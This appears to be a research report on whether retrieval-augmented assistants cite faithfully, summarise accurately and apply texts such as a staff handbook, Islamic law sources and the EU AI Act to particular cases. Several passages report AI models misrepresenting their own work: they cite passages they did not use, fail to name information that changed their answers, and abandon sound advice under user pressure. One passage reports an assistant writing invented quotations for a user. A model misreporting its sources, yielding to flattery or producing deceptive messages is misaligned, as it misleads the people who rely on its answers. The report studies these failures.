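Some systems are designed to draft an answer first and add citations later. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares them with models that cite while they write. Gao and colleagues tried an extreme version of post-hoc citation, in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a search program then attached the most similar Wikipedia passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as correct as those written from retrieved passages (38.3 against 40.4 per cent), but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 26.7 per cent. Most of the attached passages were similar to the sentence but did not support it.

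A support check can catch those mismatches, but not a model that answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, named this *post-rationalisation*. They call a citation faithful only if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This is a stricter standard than for a faithful answer, which only needs support from the text. In their example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that confirms it. It might equally cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, because the name appears there.

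If clause 1 does give five days, the citation is useful to the employee however the model arrived at the number. But a model that relies on memory can be wrong when the text and its memory differ. If the firm cuts the carry-over to three days next year, such a model could still write "five days" and cite clause 1. Tests on the old handbook would not have revealed this problem.

### Planted words and changed dates

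Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, trained to give answers grounded in documents.

1. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages each and marked which passage supported each short phrase.
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the same question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
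4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage.

The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was a random one, 57 per cent when the search had returned it but the model hadn't cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. These figures cover only the 63 to 70 per cent of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The paper's abstract reports that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, but the researchers had altered those passages to attract a citation, so the rate in ordinary answers could be far lower.

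The experiment also had no control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the results with runs in which they planted nothing. When they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Without the planted words it did so 100 per cent of the time, so the high rate came from how the researchers had selected the passages.

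The effect did appear with passages that the search had returned but the model hadn't cited. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the article on him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia result as roughly one in seven, but their counts add up to 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight.

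They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to teach a model to cite the passage it used.

It is less clear what the planting test measures. After the change, the cartoon passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to cite where the statement appears, as Khan and Bhuyan concede. The test also shows only that the citation moved. The model may still have got the answer from the Ledger article and then chosen a citation by matching words.

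Evidence from inside a model suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts affected the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts responsible for citing produced over 90 per cent of the missing citations, with almost no change in the answers. They studied whether the model cites one short document, which is a simpler decision than choosing among many clauses.

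Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether the answer came from the passages. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, it was relying on memory. This happened for 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims they could test, depending on the model. The four larger models gave citations for 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages.

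These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. An early version left the true dates in the passages' titles, and fixing this lowered one model's rate from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. Models also answered from memory more often when the false date was less plausible, which may be reasonable. When the false dates were only two to five years off, the two models tested had rates of 4.6 and 8.5 per cent. All six models were small and had open weights. Within one family the rate tended to rise with size, but nobody has shown that this continues in the largest models.

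The risk that an assistant answers from memory probably depends on how well known the text is. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce a number without any passages, 13.2 per cent of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9 per cent when it couldn't. An assistant for a famous public text, such as the Bible, should therefore answer from memory more often than one for a private handbook.

Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models were no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. Their explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, is plausible in ordinary use but doesn't fit their experiment, because the altered passages contradicted the claims. The entailment models missed changed dates, which a program that compared the numbers in each claim with those in the cited passage would have caught.

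Asking the model what it relied on doesn't help much either. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information their answer depended on. They then removed the suggestion to see whether it had made a difference. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 named it in 55 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, but also in 23 per cent of the cases where it hadn't. Balanced accuracy ranged from 50 to 66 per cent, where guessing scores 50. Models might report their use of retrieved passages more accurately than their use of suggestions from users, but the results give little reason to trust an assistant that tells the employee it used clause 1.

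### Retrieved but not read

A model can also cite a page without opening it, and so miss that the page contradicts its answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied this in web search, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. The models had to answer questions about the facts, judge single claims, supply quotations or sources, and find the one outdated line in a short fact sheet.

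The researchers compared seven configurations of six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash, gpt-oss in two sizes, Gemma 4 31B with and without reasoning, and Qwen3-8B. For each fact, every configuration received the same ten search results, with a short snippet from each page, and could open the pages. The researchers also tested Luna with its own web search. In one of those tests, dated August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna cited an old article on the company's site, having run one search and opened none of the 18 results.

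With the shared search results, gpt-oss-120b opened no page in 2.6 per cent of searches and Qwen3-8B opened none in 76 per cent, the lowest and highest rates among the models. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model opened a page and cited it. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, since the weakest model also opened the fewest pages.

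A further experiment is better evidence that reading matters. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. With the page already in its prompt, it endorsed none. gpt-oss-20b improved from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, but Qwen3-8B only from 16 to 8 of 49, so some models still make errors when they have the right page. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the later stages of processing favored the new club at first, then switched to the old club just before the answer. The prompts in that analysis also named the old club, so it could have come from the prompt as well as from the model's memory.

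Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer. Their definition concerns whether the page supports the answer, not whether the model used the page to produce it. In the fact-sheet task, 7 of 485 citations (1.4 per cent) were unfaithful when the model's verdict on the sheet was correct, compared with 53 of 91 (58 per cent) when it was wrong.

The contrast follows largely from the task. A model that spots the outdated line can cite a current page to support its correction, but if it accepts the line, any current page it cites will contradict it. Bad citations were therefore concentrated where the verdict was wrong. Overall, about 10 per cent of citations were contradicted by their page, but this figure understates how unreliable citations were when the model had failed.

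Opening the page would have exposed the error in those 53 cases. In the other 38, the page didn't contradict the model, perhaps because it was outdated too or didn't cover the point. All 12 of Luna's citations on failed sheets were in this group.

These rates don't carry over to a single handbook, which has no outdated rival pages unless an old edition is still in the index. But an agentic assistant can make a similar mistake if its search shows clause 1 and it cites that clause without displaying the exclusion below it.

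### What readers do with citations

Citations make people trust an answer more, even when the links are unrelated to it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT up to ten questions of their own and rated the answers. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The links were either search results for the answer or random links from other people's questions. Both kinds raised trust, but random links raised it less, so some participants probably noticed that the links didn't match the answers. Five citations didn't raise trust any more than one did.

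The researchers found these sources by web search after ChatGPT had answered, so it had used none of them, not even the relevant ones. The relevant links still increased trust.

Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 per cent. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but the study can't show whether checking caused their doubt or resulted from it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found similar behaviour on several commercial chatbots. On ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, people hovered over about 22 per cent of references and clicked about 12 per cent. Satisfaction stayed high even on systems with less accurate references. At ChatGPT's click rate, people would open about 12 of every 100 unsupported citations, and they wouldn't spot the problem every time.

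People whose work depends on references skip checks too. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers didn't check references thoroughly.

These rates might be higher in a workplace, where the answer affects the reader's own leave or pay. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that much of this research uses general-knowledge questions rather than the personal queries people bring to chatbots. But about half of the employees surveyed by Ali and colleagues rarely or never opened the sources.

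*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closest to testing how a reader checks an assistant against a fixed text. Participants judged whether AI-generated answers about a PDF were right. They had either the PDF alone, passages picked out of it by a keyword search, or an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both saved time, and people felt confident with either. But the explanations made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The study recommends showing passages for simple checks and suggests that readers may be more accurate on complex ones if sent to the whole document. The employee's question is complex because the cited clause looks right until she reads the next one.

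## Why are some answers shallow, and do they give the source's own position?

An answer can have a sound citation after every sentence and still give the reader very little information. The assistant could cite all three clauses for the shallow answer about leave, and the employee still wouldn't know what the conditions are. Sometimes the search returned too little of the text to support a more specific answer. In other cases the model had the relevant passages but lost the details while condensing them, or gave a general statement where the text has a precise one.

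### Questions about the whole text

Suppose an employee asks which decisions the handbook leaves to line managers. Clause 3 contains one, and a full-length handbook might have fifteen more under overtime, expenses and training. A search that passes five chunks to the model can supply about five of them. The answer will be faithful and its citations correct, but the employee won't be able to tell from it that most of the list is missing. A question about the handbook's general attitude to sick staff is even harder to answer, because no single clause states it.

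In 2024, Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft published GraphRAG, a system for such questions, in *From Local to Global*. Before anyone asks a question, a language model lists the people, places and things in the text and the relations between them. A program groups closely connected items, and the model writes a summary of each group. To answer a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each summary and merges the useful ones.

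GraphRAG was tested on podcast transcripts and news articles, with about a million tokens of each. A language model judged its answers more comprehensive than those from plain retrieval in 72 to 83 per cent of comparisons. But GraphRAG had a much smaller lead over a simpler method that summarised the source piece by piece without a graph, so most of the benefit seems to have come from covering the whole text. The judge compared the answers with each other rather than with the source, so a fuller answer could win even if parts of it were wrong.

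The other approach is to give the model the whole book. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested this with the NoCha benchmark in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024). Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. A model got credit only if it labelled both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 per cent, and no open model beat guessing. Models did much better when a single sentence was enough to check a claim than when the answer depended on the book as a whole.

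Models have improved a lot since then. With the whole book in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about four in five questions correctly in Du and colleagues' test on novels. The questions differ from NoCha's, so the scores aren't comparable. Newer models would probably do better. But both tests use questions with checkable answers, so a model could do well on them and still give a minor theme too much space when someone asks what a book is mainly about.

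### How summaries lose their qualifications

A model that has read the whole text still has to shorten it, and the words that limit a claim are easy to drop. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, and looked for three kinds of broadening:

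- A statement about a specific group or number becomes a statement about a whole category, as when "75 per cent of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve".
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one, so a finding about one sample reads like a standing fact.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

The odds that a summary contained at least one such broad conclusion were twice those for the original abstracts. The table shows the share of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts under three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one with an added instruction to work step by step, and one with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

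| Text | Plain prompt | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Asking for accuracy made the models overgeneralise more. Newer models also tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, although the Claude models, old and new, didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent. A builder can easily change this setting, but someone using an ordinary chat window usually can't.

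Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who summarise medical articles for the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. That comparison included only GPT-4 models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it doesn't show that Claude is worse than a human expert.

The measure is also fairly strict. A change from "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts as a broadening, although many readers wouldn't notice the difference. The researchers didn't assess whether the broader claim was justified. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier.

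Handbooks and statutes already state general rules in the present tense, so the tense matters less there. An assistant is most likely to lose the words "may", "unless" and "after long illness". If it condenses the three clauses to "Staff can carry over five days, and managers can approve more", it loses the exclusion in clause 2 and the condition in clause 3.

### Settling for the principle

Some evidence suggests that models explain the idea behind a rule more accurately than they state its terms. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions about Islamic law, based on 38 legal texts from seven schools of law. The models answered from memory, without retrieval. GPT-5 was right on 78 per cent of questions about the reason for a ruling, but on only 47 per cent of those that asked for a list of a ruling's conditions. All nine models showed the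 same pattern.

Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that the models reason well about broad principles but lack exact knowledge of the texts. The grading may explain part of the gap, since a list loses marks for every missing condition, while a general explanation can satisfy the grader in many ways. An assistant with the right page in its prompt should list conditions far better than these models did. But if the search misses that page, the model can answer from the general principle instead, and its answer may sound learned but give the reader nothing to act on.

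Support scores don't penalise omissions, so a builder who keeps adjusting the prompt to raise the score may unintentionally make the assistant vaguer, with fewer and safer claims.

### Emphasis, disagreement and silence

Even a detailed answer can misrepresent its source. Retrieval tends to hide how much weight the text gives each subject, whether it reports several views on a question, and which questions it leaves open.

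The search ranks chunks by their similarity to the question, so a remark in a footnote can rank above the central chapter. The model then writes as if the five chunks it received were the text's main points on the subject. The search also hides gaps in the text, because it always returns its closest matches, even when none of them answers the question. The model has to notice that the answer is missing, as when the handbook doesn't say whether clause 3 covers fixed-term staff.

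Sunni Islam has four main schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), which regard one another as valid but often disagree. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,013 multiple-choice questions, gives the example of praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The Hanbali school considers this an obligation on each individual, the Shafi'i school considers it an obligation on the community as a whole, and the Maliki school only recommends it.

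A reference book would set out all these positions, probably in separate paragraphs. If the search returns only the Hanbali paragraph, the assistant may tell a Maliki reader that he is obliged to pray in congregation. The citation leads to a real page that supports the sentence, so the reader has no reason to suspect that his own school is more lenient. The same could happen with a clinical guideline that records a dissenting view, or a court judgment with majority and minority opinions.

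### Can a model learn an author's views?

A developer can train a model on an author's works instead of searching them for each question, so that the model might pick up the author's outlook as a whole. Two studies tried this without retrieval.

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without choosing the best ones. Then 425 people tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on his work among them succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

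Experts preferred a machine-written answer to Dennett's own about half the time, which is remarkable for such an old model. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues caution that the model did not reliably give Dennett's position. An answer can use a philosopher's vocabulary and favourite kinds of example to defend something he would have rejected. Ordinary readers are unlikely to notice this if even experts have trouble telling the difference.

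The other study, *Beyond Profile* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate Lu Xun, a Chinese writer known for his critical essays on society. The model was trained on 638 of his essays, on questions about his views, and on rewriting plain sentences in his style. A language model then graded the trained model's answers to new questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

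| Model | Views | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| GPT-4o | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on Lu Xun | 3.21 | 2.89 |

With training, the small model matched GPT-4o on Lu Xun's views and beat it on style. Two human graders rated the trained model higher on both, scoring it 3.76 out of 5 on views, compared with 3.49 for GPT-4o. Neither score is especially high.

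GPT-4o wrote the test's questions and reference answers from the essays, so the grades measure agreement with GPT-4o's reading of Lu Xun. If GPT-4o missed his irony or a change of mind between two essays, a model that missed the same things would still score well.

One multiple-choice question asked why Chinese literature had not progressed. In the relevant essay, Lu Xun attributes this to the absence of real revolution and progress in the country. The trained model chose this answer. GPT-4o, which was not given the essay, instead chose a plausible general answer that many critics might have given, the excessive influence of old-school figures.

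### Ansari, an assistant restricted to Islamic sources

Ansari has answered questions about Islam since June 2023. It is one of the best-documented assistants of the kind this report covers, although its sources are far larger than a single handbook. Its makers describe it in *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), so most of what is known about its design and use comes from people with a stake in its success.

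The assistant can search the Qur'an, collections of hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did), an encyclopaedia of Islamic law with about 18,000 pages, and a reference work of Qur'anic commentary. It currently runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash and uses agentic search, with one tool for each kind of source. The model can search up to ten times per question, but no more than three times in a row with the same tool. When it reaches a limit, it must answer as well as it can from what it has found.

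A typical conversation takes up about 100,000 tokens and costs about 10 US cents.

The system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every question, settles several matters of doctrine. It places Ansari in the Sunni tradition. The model may cite hadith only from search results and may not attribute a ruling to a scholar without a reference. On disputed questions, it must present the main positions and put consensus first, and it must not present minority opinions as mainstream or declare one legitimate position correct.

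These rules are reasonable, but they come from the assistant's makers rather than its sources. Someone has to decide which opinions count as minority ones, and a reader who wants to know about a minority view might learn less from the assistant than from the encyclopaedia. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is as much a theological document as a technical one, and they publish it so that anyone can inspect it. Builders of secular assistants make similar choices when they tell a model to "give a clear answer" or "mention exceptions only where relevant", but they usually don't publish them.

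### What 140,000 conversations show

By March 2026, Ansari had handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages. In a sample of 10,000, people asked about practice, such as whether anaesthesia breaks a fast, nearly as often as they asked for help understanding a text or doctrine. A smaller group wrote in grief or anxiety.

About 65 per cent of Ansari's answers cite primary sources, which is low for an assistant whose makers say it answers only from what it retrieves. Some of the rest are probably replies to greetings, off-topic requests or follow-ups that need no source. The figure may also include conversations from before Ansari gained retrieval in about October 2024. But the design lets the model answer without searching, so some substantive answers probably come from what it learned in training.

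In a sample of 22,081 conversations, Ansari searched the Qur'an in 51.6 per cent and hadith in 43.8 per cent, but the commentary in only 3.2 per cent. The current version introduced the commentary tool, so some of the conversations may predate it. Even so, Ansari seems to quote verses far more often than it looks up scholars' interpretations of them. When the meaning of a verse is disputed, the interpretation in Ansari's answer may well come from the model rather than from the sources.

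### How well does Ansari do in tests?

Elmahjub and colleagues ran IslamicLegalBench on Ansari themselves, which makes it the most independent of the tests that Ansari's makers report. Ansari was using Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time. The other two models in the table had no sources to search.

| Result | Ansari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64.5% | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| Hallucination | 21.4% | 19.2% | 21.3% |
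| Correct on basic recall | 78.4% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Correct on listing conditions and comparing rules | 43.6% | 45.7% | 54.0% |
| Correct on reasons, analogies and maxims | 59.4% | 67.4% | 64.6% |
| False premises challenged | 49 of 51 | 47 of 51 | 42 of 51 |

The three rows by type of question are averages of the published task scores, which for Claude and GPT-5 appear in neither paper.

Ansari, using its library, did about as well as GPT-5 from memory. The overall scores are too coarse to rank the three systems. They give 13 types of task equal weight, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. Two more correct answers on the five-question task would raise a system's overall score by 3 points, which is nearly the gap between Ansari and GPT-5.

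The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because it doesn't include a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Ansari's tools. Ansari's sources don't include most of the 38 books behind the questions, though its encyclopaedia may report many of the same rulings. An assistant that kept strictly to these sources would have declined a fair number of the questions. Ansari declined 0.4 per cent, which suggests it often answered from knowledge the model gained in training.

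Elmahjub and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with partly correct answers that contain something invented or misattributed. Incorrect answers make up 11.2 percentage points of Ansari's 21.4% hallucination rate, so the rate doesn't mean that Ansari made up a source in a fifth of its answers.

Ansari's best result was on questions with a false premise. In one, the premise is that the jurist Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a certain contract of sale, when he required six. Ansari challenged 96.1 per cent of these premises, compared with 82.4 per cent for GPT-5. Claude challenged 92.2 per cent without any sources, just two questions fewer than Ansari, although looking things up should help with such questions. Of the 51 questions, 45 concern a book's author, period or school, so the result is weak evidence of whether Ansari would correct a believer who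 has misunderstood a rule.

In May 2026, Ansari ranked first with 94.2 per cent on the public leaderboard of IslamicMMLU, where developers submit their own systems. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.8 per cent without Ansari's sources and did better than Ansari on the law questions, with 89.1 per cent against 87.2. Ansari's makers also report a test during Ramadan in which people rated answers to 34 questions and found no hallucinations. That is encouraging, but a system that hallucinated in 8 per cent of its answers would still have about a 6 per cent chance of answering 34 questions without a hallucination.

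In an earlier outside test, two methods of grading favored different systems. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) had Ansari, GPT-4o and a third system write essays on 50 titles from Islamic blogs. When an automated grader scored each essay separately, GPT-4o scored higher than Ansari on Islamic accuracy, 3.93 to 3.68 out of 5. When another automated grader compared the essays side by side, it rated Ansari's the most accurate for 42 of the 50 titles.

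### A lean towards one school

IslamicMMLU includes 800 questions that test whether a system favours one of the four Sunni schools. Each question asks for the ruling on a subject without naming a school, and offers four answers, each correct in a different school. A system with no preference would choose each school's answer about 25 per cent of the time. Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school, although it is prompted not to single out one legitimate position as correct.

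Kadous and colleagues report the direction of the lean but not its size. With 800 questions, even a deviation of about 3 percentage points from 25% would be hard to attribute to chance, so the lean could be small. The test also makes a system reply with a single letter, while a user who asks Ansari an open question could get several positions side by side, as the prompt requires.

The lean matters most when an answer can give only one ruling, for instance because the user wants a yes or no. Abdelaal and colleagues point out that someone may then adopt a ruling that his own school doesn't endorse. A builder could reduce this risk by having the assistant ask which school the user follows, or name the school behind each ruling.

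### Citing scripture and giving good advice

An assistant that knows its sources and quotes them may still give poor advice. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tries to measure the advice itself. Waleed Kadous is also the lead author of the report on Ansari, so this is not an independent test of Ansari.

The benchmark has 140 personal dilemmas based on a classical collection of verses and hadith arranged by virtue. After the first reply, the user pushes back in one of six ways, such as insisting, flattering the assistant or appealing to its sympathy. Two language models then grade the advice using the verses and hadith from the relevant chapter. Grades run from −1 (the advice approves or assists a wrong) to +1 (it is truthful and kind, and leaves the person better disposed). The two models gave the same grade 66 per cent of the time.

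When the dilemma had nothing to do with Islam and the user hadn't mentioned a religion, Ansari cited scripture in 97 per cent of its first replies, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for the general models. Ansari also had the best score after the pushback in the version where users didn't state their faith, +0.48, while its underlying model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored −0.26. This contrast partly reflects the benchmark's scoring criteria. A secular answer to someone who hasn't mentioned religion may be good advice by another standard.

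Most of Ansari's advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both systems a one-page guide to good companionship. Gemini then scored +0.70 without any sources and Ansari scored +0.66, too close to say which was better. For this kind of question, instructions about how to advise people seem to have helped about as much as the entire library.

Ansari also retracted sound advice when users pushed back. Its score fell by 0.60 when they insisted and by 0.59 when they made a personal appeal, almost exactly as much as Gemini's. An assistant can therefore start with its source's position and abandon it under pressure. Adding an instruction not to retract sound advice because someone is hurt or insistent raised Ansari's overall score from +0.48 to +0.84.

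In one dilemma, a user wants to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each of them affectionate things that the other never said. Ansari found a genuine tradition that permits a well-meant lie to make peace, told the user that the plan was "highly praised", and wrote the false messages. Gemini, when given the one-page guide, which warns against inventing quotations, refused and suggested truthful alternatives. Kadous and Olsen treat Ansari's answer as a clear misuse of a real text, and the judges gave it the lowest grade. But the tradition, as Kadous and Olsen describe it, comes close to covering what the user proposed. Scholars of Islamic law would have to judge whether it extends to invented quotations, and no panel of scholars has formally reviewed the dilemmas or the grades.

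## What goes wrong when the text is applied to a particular case?

A rule covers a type of case, and whoever applies it has to work out whether a particular case belongs to that type. An assistant can quote a rule exactly, cite it correctly and still get this wrong. A careful human adviser would go through roughly four steps:

1. Establish the facts that the answer depends on.
2. Find every provision that bears on those facts.
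3. Check the definitions, the exceptions and the dates from which each provision applies.
4. Draw a conclusion, or explain which missing fact or unclear wording prevents one.

An assistant that skips any of the first three steps can tell the employee with unused leave "you may carry over five days". It may have been unaware of her fixed-term contract, failed to find clause 2, or failed to recognise the clause as an exception, and she can't tell from the answer which of these happened.

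### The test on the EU AI Act

Researchers have probably tested assistants on the EU AI Act more thoroughly than on any other single text. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), for example, is a dataset for tasks such as finding the relevant article and working out a system's risk level. The Act is a good test of applying rules because a firm's duties depend on what its AI system is for and on the firm's role. A *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a *deployer* uses one in its work. Systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, are *high-risk* and come with the heaviest duties; most of these purposes are listed in Annex III.

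Virgolin and colleagues published the most informative test in November 2026. The German company regenold paid for it and invited about 50 firms and universities to enter, and five did. One of the three general baselines was GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval system that gave it five excerpts of the Act. Each of the 110 questions had up to five criteria, and GPT-5.4 judged whether an answer met them.

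The test had two modes. In the first, the assistant answered the question. In the second, the question came at the end of a longer conversation, and a simulated user then objected to the answer and asked again. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the answer met every criterion. The overall scores are for the first mode, calculated from the published results.

| Assistant | Fully right, single question | Fully right, after the objection | Overall score |
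|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 | 86.4 | 92 |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3 | 87.0 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 with five excerpts | 89.4 | 89.1 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1 | 84.8 | 83 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2 | 80.0 | 76 |
| Undisclosed model with built-in search | 70.9 | 76.7 | 71 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6 | 85.2 | 65 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7 | 61.8 | 61 |

One question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so the top four assistants were within about two questions of each other in the first mode. A retrieval system with default settings did as well as the best specialised products. Plain retrieval did better here than on novels or government accounts, likely because most questions needed only one or two articles of the Act and GPT-5.5 probably knew much of it already. The test didn't include GPT-5.5 without any text, so it can't show how much the five excerpts helped.

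The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, which include speed, tone, and the brevity of both the answer and its list of references, so it doesn't rank the assistants by correctness alone. The test didn't measure faithfulness. An answer twice as long as the model answer gets half marks for brevity, even if the extra words are a necessary warning. Each second of waiting takes a point off the speed score. The undisclosed model therefore ranks above the anonymous company's assistant, although it got about ten fewer questions fully right. Pharos Labs leads mainly because its answers are short and have few references. On the four measures of whether answers and references were correct, its geometric mean is 93.4, the same as GPT-5.5's with five excerpts and lower than Ansvar AI's 94.9.

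### Facts that nobody supplied

Virgolin and colleagues wrote the relevant facts into their questions, but someone who needs advice often doesn't know which facts matter. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 online tools that tell firms how the Act applies to their AI systems. Eight are questionnaires, two analyse technical material, and two are conversational, so most of this evidence concerns fixed decision trees rather than language models. A chat assistant faces the same problem, though, when a user leaves out a relevant fact.

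None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's description was complete or consistent. One questionnaire classed a system as prohibited if the user said it performed "real-time biometric identification". The ban concerns identification in public places for law enforcement, so a private company with a lawful system had to answer falsely to continue.

Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. All eight questionnaires listed duties, but only four determined the user's role. A firm that only uses a recruitment tool could therefore receive the duties of the company that built it, such as preparing technical documentation, and miss its own duty to have people oversee the tool.

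The result can also depend on which language model a tool uses. One of the conversational tools, a custom version of ChatGPT, wrongly classed a system as prohibited when the tool ran on GPT-4o. With the same prompt on GPT-5, it correctly classed the system as high-risk.

### One provision found, its companion missed

One question in the test by Virgolin and colleagues is about a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government. The contractor licenses an AI system, fine-tunes it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The contractor asks which parts of the Act it should read to classify the system and itself, and whether it must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

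The contractor needs Article 6 and point 2 of Annex III to find out whether the system is high-risk, and Article 25 to find out whether the rebranding makes the contractor the provider. If so, it has a provider's duties under Article 16. It also uses the system, so it has a deployer's duties under Article 26.

The judge graded every answer three times, which gives 48 verdicts per question across eight assistants and two modes. In 39 of the 48, the answer failed the criterion requiring both Article 16 and Article 26. Pharos Labs's assistant gave only the provider's duties, so a contractor who followed its advice would not have prepared for the deployer's. Of the 16 lists of references, one per assistant and mode, 15 lacked at least one expected provision.

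The question about fundamental rights has the same structure as clauses 1 and 2 of the handbook. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment is compulsory for private companies that provide public services and deploy high-risk systems, except for systems in the area covered by point 2 of Annex III. Gas supply is in that area. An assistant that found the general rule but missed the exception would tell the contractor to carry out an unnecessary assessment.

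The contractor also hasn't explained what its system does, which matters because point 2 covers only systems used as safety components in running the gas supply and similar infrastructure, as the law firm Freshfields explains. If the system sorts customers' emails, it probably isn't high-risk. If it scores customers' creditworthiness, a different point of Annex III applies and the contractor does need the assessment. The criteria avoid this problem because they mainly cover which provisions to read, but a good adviser would ask what the system is for.

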